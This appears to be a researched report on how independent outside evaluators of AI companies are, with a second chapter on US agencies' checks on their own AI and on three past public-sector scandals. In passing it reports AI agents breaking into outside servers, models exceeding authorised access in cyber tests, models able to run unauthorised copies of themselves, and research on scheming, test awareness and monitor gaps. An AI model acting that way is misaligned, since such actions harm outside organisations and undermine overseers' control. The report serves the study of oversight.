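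## How independent are the outsiders who test AI companies' models?

In 2025, outsiders who tested OpenAI's models before release needed OpenAI's written approval to publish their research. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices, and Anthropic had given up its veto over one group's conclusions. But the companies still choose which evaluators to admit and strongly influence how much of the evidence the public sees.

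### What testers signed in 2025

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 classed a tester's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information, along with the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released to the public by the time the tester wanted to publish. If a tester found a serious fault in a model and OpenAI then kept that model for internal use, the tester needed permission to mention the fault. The contract's terms were also confidential, which made it hard for testers to tell readers what they had agreed to.

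Some of this has an ordinary justification, since testers sometimes worked with models that answer any request, however harmful, and careless publication could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI also approved reports on its models by METR, by the security company Irregular, and by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers. But outsiders cannot count the reports OpenAI turned down, or the criticisms testers left out because they expected a refusal. Oostrom's study of drug trials is a reason to worry about selective publication.

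Some outsiders had a smaller role. Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version without safeguards and to score how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used their survey answers in its own assessment of whether to launch.

Testers also tended to arrive only when the model was almost ready for release. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, gives several reasons why this is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can examine those by testing the model alone. A model may also notice that it is being tested. Apollo adds that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.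 Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants work as an embedded evaluator, but what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 supports the argument.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei said Anthropic would start without waiting for anyone else. He compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

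According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. When they signed the White House Accord, the companies also made a vaguer promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It supplied six METR staff with company equipment and a place to work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it.

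*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some of the redactions were hard even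 to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Because of heavy redaction, readers know what METR thinks but can't check most of its reasons. They have to trust METR, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement only if METR has less to gain than Anthropic from a reassuring answer, so METR's independence matters more when its reasons are redacted.

Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away whatever authority METR has.

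Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's access, but the point about authority still holds. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, because their power comes from the law, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. The effect of the social ties is harder to judge, since they could make METR's staff reluctant to embarrass people they know but may also help METR learn things a stranger would not hear.

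### Accenture as evaluator and customer

Anthropic's other large partner has a more obvious conflict of interest. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes red-teaming Anthropic's models and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest $1 billion or more over five years.

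Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or the government but says neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not seem to meet that standard if Anthropic pays it and Accenture's staff rely on Anthropic's software. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so an alarming report could hurt its main business even if Anthropic took the criticism well.

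Accenture does have many other clients, so losing Anthropic would hurt it less than it would hurt a small evaluator with only a few. Its size might also let it put more people on the work than METR can. But having many clients did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. Anthropic has admitted that it would prefer another system, which is welcome but does not make the present one more independent.

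### OpenAI's pilots

On 22 September OpenAI published its own plans for outside assessment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted several assessors to examine its safety cases, structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. The assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions they had set, and whether training rewards a model for deception. They would also test safeguards under realistic conditions.

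AI companies would get time to fix problems before the assessors published them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a company broke its own rules last month, because there is nothing to repair and the delay mainly helps the company.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. The questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) include whether training encourages this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

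Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on these subjects, testing OpenAI's anti-scheming training and finding that a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. This experience will help Apollo ask good questions, but it also means that Apollo will be judging a company with which it has done joint research, on methods it has helped to test. Mählmann's findings on long relationships with rating agencies are a reason for caution.

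At OpenAI, METR's staff are asking, among other things, how models misbehaved during the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and what OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring itself.

Goodfire is closer to a specialist supplier than to an inspector, though its work at OpenAI may be very useful. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

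### Transluce's terms in detail

The fourth organisation, a nonprofit research lab called Transluce, published its conditions in unusual detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026. They will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Their role is close to an internal auditor's because they will mainly be checking OpenAI's own tests.

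Transluce's staff can use a few of OpenAI's models, including at least one that is only for internal use, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They have to ask for anything more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to hesitate before refusing.

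Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes the simplest form of issuer-pays, where a company pays its own assessor. OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Transluce still needs OpenAI's computers, and a thorough assessment can require a lot of computing.

OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team in advance, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is reasonable because the team sees the company's most valuable secrets. But OpenAI could reject a known critic and claim security concerns, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the claim was true.

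Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The second category is very broad because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers ran on models that OpenAI was not about to release, so the public will learn least about the kind of model that has already caused trouble.

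The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the unredacted findings. Its directors seem to have no staff of their own and otherwise depend on what management tells them, so six weeks of work by outside specialists could be very valuable to them. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or directly to the committee.

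These terms are clearly better than those of the 2025 contracts because Transluce can publish the conditions it works under, whereas the earlier contracts made the conditions confidential. But Transluce may be writing a critical report about OpenAI while negotiating with it for more access, because the two intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details.

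### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about all four pilots. Each assessor can look at only a narrow set of things, and Von Arx thought only two of the four could really talk to employees. None can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work with each other.

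OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who can talk to Apollo privately. If anyone else on staff contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list knows that her team skipped a safety test. She can't tell Apollo privately, and the dismissal of the three safety researchers may make her wary of trying.

Even if she is on the list, Apollo cannot publish what she says unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistaken employees, but it also makes the evidence most likely to embarrass the company the hardest to publish. Apollo has an important protection in that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

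OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving them "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

Mowshowitz thinks the partners are credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. But he thinks the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise, and it worries him that OpenAI described them as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning that promise. He hopes the pilots will lead to something better.

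The critics are right about the promise. Anthropic's example complicates both sides' arguments about whether the limits are reasonable. Anthropic gave METR much wider access, which suggests that OpenAI could have done so too, but Anthropic then redacted most of the best evidence. A company that shows its evaluators everything has more to cut from their reports, so the public does not necessarily learn more when access is wide. Wide access does make the evaluator's conclusion better informed, which matters a lot to readers who trust the evaluator.

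### Four kinds of tester

The table compares four kinds of tester on the six features of independence. The embedded evaluator is Transluce at OpenAI, and the contracted tester works under OpenAI's 2025 terms.

| Feature | Internal red team | Contracted tester | Embedded evaluator | Uninvited researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The company | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Nobody |
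| Who can remove it | The company | No rule in the published terms | The pilot ends after six weeks; OpenAI decides on any further access | Nobody, though the company can close an account |
| Who pays it | The company | OpenAI offers money or free use of its models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | An employer, a donor or nobody |
| What it can see | Whatever management allows, often a great deal | Models meant for release, and more if the test requires it | A few models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records | The released product |
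| What it can stop | Nothing, unless management gives it that power | Nothing | Nothing, but it can go to a board committee that can halt a release | Nothing |
| What it can publish | What the company approves | What OpenAI approves in writing | Its own report on released models, subject to redactions | Almost anything lawful |

Testers with more access to a company's models are generally less free to publish what they find. An internal red team may know about a fault for months without being able to disclose it. Researchers who test a model uninvited can publish a fault the day they find it, but they can't start until the company releases the model, and they don't know how the company trained it or what its own tests found.

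Embedded evaluators are an attempt to get some of both. They cannot replace uninvited researchers, because a company that disliked all its embedded evaluators could choose different ones. Uninvited researchers can also check the evaluators' work by repeating a published test on the released model. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

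### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, lists the minimum conditions an outside evaluation should meet to count as independent. For example, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares in the developer or its competitors. Evaluators fill in a checklist to show readers which conditions an evaluation met. Transluce plans to use the standard when it reports on its work at OpenAI.

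Bak-Coleman thinks that AEF-1 has large gaps. The checklist covers whether anybody on the evaluation currently works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they left such a job last month or will start one next month. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

He cites one of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR, who was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. He points out that METR's answer of "No" to the question about simultaneous employment was still accurate. A contributor to another METR report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, and the checklist did not show it. Another researcher had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and was credited as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, then later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated the same model.

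AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but if it did, AEF-1's rule against control by the developer would not prevent the arrangement. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

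Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can do nothing about an evaluator's hope of being invited back. He illustrates this with an invented evaluator who worries that he will lose a job offer and his next assignment unless his report is glowing. He complains that donors who fund evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the forum's members have close ties to the industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two.

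The closest thing to a reply came before this criticism. After Bak-Coleman wrote an earlier post about the forum, people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1, and he published his objections to AEF-1 on 3 December 2026. Other measures may also address some of the gaps. For example, OpenAI has rules on conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods for its four pilots, but this means the company being assessed sets the rules on its evaluators' conflicts.

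Bak-Coleman's criticism of the employment question seems right, and the question would be easy to fix. The forum could ask about employment over the past four years and any current job talks. Disclosing these ties would not have to exclude anyone. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned at AI companies, so a strict ban on such ties might leave evaluators as poorly informed as NASA's engineers were about Starliner. METR seems to have accepted disclosure in practice, since Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own list of disclosures.

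Fear of losing access is much harder to fix, because no form can stop an evaluator from caring about being invited back next year. Someone other than the developer would have to decide who gets access, as would happen under the proposals for pooled funding.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

If outside evaluators were as compromised as their harshest critics suspect, they would rarely find anything that embarrasses the companies whose models they test. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available test of this.

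In May 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about what the model could do. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, badly framed questions, and answer options that were not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the model look safer. In a survey of ten people, a mistake like that would change the result by ten percentage points.

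METR also objected, more basically, that Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research and so overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed research up well before then. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

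METR published two versions of this review. Anthropic planned to correct its report, and the second version covers the changes METR expected. METR recommended that people read the first, which judges the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. If people relied on the second, a company could submit a weak argument, repair it with the reviewer's help, and publish it alongside a favourable review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes some of the private material METR could draw on, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

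On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the next important review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

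The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders need this kind of access to find such discrepancies.

The conditions for this review were worse than those METR has had since. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But readers know how Anthropic used its powers only because METR was able to tell them.

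On 5 November METR published a further review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on its new, wider access. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is serious because an early warning is meant to make a company act before the risk becomes high.

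In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but rejected a good part of the argument for it. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low and Anthropic made a poor case for that. A less comfortable one is that evaluators find it easier to criticise a company's evidence than to tell the public that its models are dangerous. The reviews so far don't show which explanation is right, because METR has not yet had to report that Anthropic was wrong about the risk itself. Still, METR's criticisms were specific and unflattering, and an evaluator under the company's influence would be unlikely to call its report "far from adequate".

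### Problems that insiders had missed

Outsiders have also found problems that company staff had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff realised the search had missed a set of tests with internet access. Those tests included a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

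Anthropic's staff, rather than METR, found the fourth incident, because they were preparing to show their work to somebody else. Outside review can have this benefit even if the reviewer is not especially clever or brave, as long as staff expect the reviewer to look at the underlying records as well as the summary.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that in 9 of its 43 test runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, so the incident shows that outside testers can cause accidents as well as discover problems. Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident alongside an independent one, so readers can compare the two.

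A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, outside reviewers of gpt-oss, including METR, persuaded the company to change the experiments it used to estimate the model's worst-case abilities. METR's later investigation of the Hugging Face incident had less chance to prevent anything, because OpenAI asked for it after the break-in.

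METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is the most ambitious outside assessment so far and covered four companies at once. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

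METR examined whether AI systems inside a company might start running copies of themselves, or otherwise pursue their own goals, without permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to do this on a small scale, but were still too clumsy to do meaningful damage.

No company could have supported a conclusion about all four in its own safety report, because no company can inspect its competitors. METR also designed the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals, regardless of when companies launch models. Repeated assessments could eventually give outsiders comparable results like those King and Lenox had for chemical plants. But the four AI companies volunteered, and a company that expects to look worse next time can decline to take part.

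## How do civilian agencies check the AI they use themselves?

A civilian agency in the United States has to test AI before using it for important decisions about people. But the agency runs the tests, approves the results and can excuse itself from many of the rules. The rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, known as M-25-21. The memorandum covers a fast-growing number of systems. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier.

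### What M-25-21 requires

The strict rules apply only to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for agency decisions or actions that have a legal, binding, material or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including face recognition by police, risk assessments of immigrants, medical diagnosis, hiring, and the detection of benefit fraud.

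Before using such a system, the agency must test it under realistic conditions. If the supplier won't share the code, the agency can query the system and examine the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency has to monitor the system, train the staff who use it, maintain suitable human oversight, collect feedback and, where appropriate, let people appeal.

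The reviewer has limited independence. OMB requires only that the reviewer had no part in the development, so the reviewer and the developers may have the same boss. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale from 0 to 3, that arrangement would score 1. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments but does not have to follow them. OMB encourages agencies to choose someone for this role who is accountable for what the AI is supposed to achieve. Such a person knows the programme well and will have to answer for a failure, but also has the most to gain from an early start.

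Each agency's chief AI officer has to promote AI, oversee compliance with the rules, and decide on waivers, so a single job carries a dual mandate. A system can avoid the required practices in four main ways.

| Way out | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The use is not high-impact | An agency official, who must notify the chief AI officer in writing if OMB presumes that it is | The output is not a principal basis for the decision |
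| The use is a pilot | The chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration, with the usual practices where practicable |
| The agency waives a practice | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work |
| The system is out of scope | No special decision needed | It follows only rules that people wrote, or is part of a national security system |

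A waiver is the most demanding of these. The chief AI officer must base it on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary where the law allows.

### One app, from launch to paperwork

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to identify people during operations. An officer photographs a face or an identity document, or captures fingerprints. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose software looks for matches in government records. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

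ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, and DHS classed it as high-impact. Eight months later, the app's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* still listed its pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". The impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process were also unfinished. ICE had not tested the matching models itself, because CBP owned them.

OMB had given agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the required practices or stop using the system, so ICE may not have broken the rules by starting early. But a test meant to inform the decision to launch can't do so once officers have used the app for months. When the deadline passed, DHS had not published an update, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. An update dated 12 June called the monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights "sufficient". EconoTimes' *GAO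 Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the update gave no monitoring results or performance rate.

Privacy officers at ICE and CBP found in a preliminary review, quoted by Biometric Update, that the Mobile Fortify app "requires a Privacy Impact Assessment". In a November 2025 letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), a coalition objected that ICE had not done one specifically for Mobile Fortify. An independent federal board would normally look into such a discrepancy, but Biometric Update describes that board as virtually incapacitated, with few members left.

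### Which systems count as high-impact?

Agencies have a strong reason to decide that a system is not high-impact, since the decision removes most of the work of checking it. In January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The second group includes ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help ICE find people. DHS argues that ELITE only supplies addresses, which officers check before they act.

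Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this kind of defence a fallacy. OMB's wording partly supports each side. An AI system can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it, but a system can also be high-impact even if a person reviews its output. The answer depends on how much the reviewers rely on that output. If officers almost never reject a suggestion, the tool is in practice making the decision. DHS could help settle the argument by publishing how often officers reject suggestions.

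DHS reclassified more systems in the summer. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that CBP had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguards it had listed. ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although DHS had reported it as operational since September 2025. But DHS also upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact, and ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people in immigration cases were to abscond.

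Other agencies have used the same discretion. In April the Energy Department reclassified two deployed systems as not high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs moved four out of use or back to an earlier stage. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 remaining deployed high-impact systems, which is one of the better public records. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*), although hiring is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses.

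### What auditors found

Agencies' own inspectors general have tested some of these judgements. The Small Business Administration's inspector general examined a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

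Staff at the US tax service (IRS) told auditors they had checked the data behind the agency's AI systems, but four of the five cases in the audit had no documents describing the tests. Without those records, nobody else can tell whether the tests were good. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that the IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

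Public inventories also leave a lot out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65 of the IRS's 126 active AI uses were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The EU does not publish its register of police and migration systems. An earlier audit by the DHS inspector general found that the department had left 66 uses out of its public inventory without a formal justification.

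GAO concluded in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. GAO checked only what the filing contained, which is little evidence of whether the systems work. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards. In 2024, GAO had found that DHS did not verify whether the systems in its inventory were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries GAO examined was not.

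OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to report formal waivers, but FedScoop's April survey found hardly any. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it did not class the tool as high-impact. Reclassifying a system is usually easier than renewing a waiver every year, so the small number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance. Waivers may soon matter more at DHS. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the department's October 2026 policy lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses.

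Agencies sometimes refuse to hand over the records auditors need. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that agencies withheld records GAO needed to review data access by DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, and that two disputed GAO's authority to investigate. That review was not about AI, but an AI audit could meet the same obstacle. M-25-21 also has no fines, so an agency that ignores it risks even less than the polluting public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's study.

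### Robodebt

It is too early to know how much harm weak checks on federal AI have done. Three older scandals show more fully how public bodies respond when their own people warn them. The systems were much simpler than today's AI. One averaged incomes, another ranked benefit applications, and the third kept accounts.

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If recipients did not supply details, the system divided the annual figure by the 26 fortnights in a year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, so the system treated her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It then calculated a debt. Recipients had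 to disprove such debts, often with payslips that were years old.

The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. In December 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging income did not fit the legislation. The proposal cabinet received a few months later did not mention averaging and said that no new law was needed. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the head of Human Services that the scheme was producing false debts, but the scheme continued.

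Outsiders also had chances to stop it. A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government kept using the method and did not appeal, though an appeal would have led to a more prominent ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated that year but did not decide whether the scheme was lawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

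The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, while facing a Federal Court case. Days later, nearly five years after the lawyers' warning, it conceded that the debt in that case was unlawful. The government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid part of parents' childcare costs and checked their applications for fraud. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to give new ones a risk score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores without knowing why the scores were high.

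The worst harm came from a harsh reading of the law, under which a parent who could not prove a small part of the cost might have to return a whole year's benefit. The model did not determine how much anyone had to repay. Officials also investigated groups of parents without using the model, and in one case stopped payments to hundreds of families who used the same childminding agency.

Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the authority, examined that case and wrote in March 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of her memo only in late 2020. The national ombudsman publicly recommended compensation in August 2017, but that also had little immediate effect.

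Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. In October 2019, more than two and a half years after Palmen's memo, the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading it had upheld for years. A parliamentary inquiry described "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, almost four years after the memo, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The risk model was not involved in every case, and nobody has a reliable count of the cases where it was.

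### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office, a government-owned company rather than an agency, ran an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. The Post Office investigated branch managers when Horizon showed missing money, and in England and Wales it also prosecuted them, using Horizon's figures as evidence. Horizon had faults that could make it show shortfalls when no money was missing.

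In 2010 a senior Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending the system. He later told a public inquiry that his superiors had asked him only for reasons to be confident in it. His report advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose any such review in court.

The clearest warning came in July 2013 from Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm working for the Post Office. He advised that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had known about faults and not disclosed them. The Post Office brought few further prosecutions, but it did not give the advice to people it had already convicted, who first saw it in 2020. Forensic accountants hired by the Post Office also reported faults in 2013, and it ended their contract in 2015.

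The Post Office's defence of Horizon finally failed in a lawsuit brought by 555 branch managers. In December 2019, more than six years after Clarke's advice and about twenty years after Horizon was introduced, the High Court ruled that the system had not been reliable. More than 900 people had been convicted, about 700 of them in the Post Office's own prosecutions. Thousands more had lost money, and the public inquiry heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

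### What the scandals have in common

In all three cases, someone inside or working for the institution saw a serious problem and put it in writing. A rule about what had to happen next would have helped more than better detection. The warnings went to people who were already committed to the programme and had a good deal to lose by accepting them. The Australian government had counted on the savings in its budget, and the Post Office feared for its past convictions.

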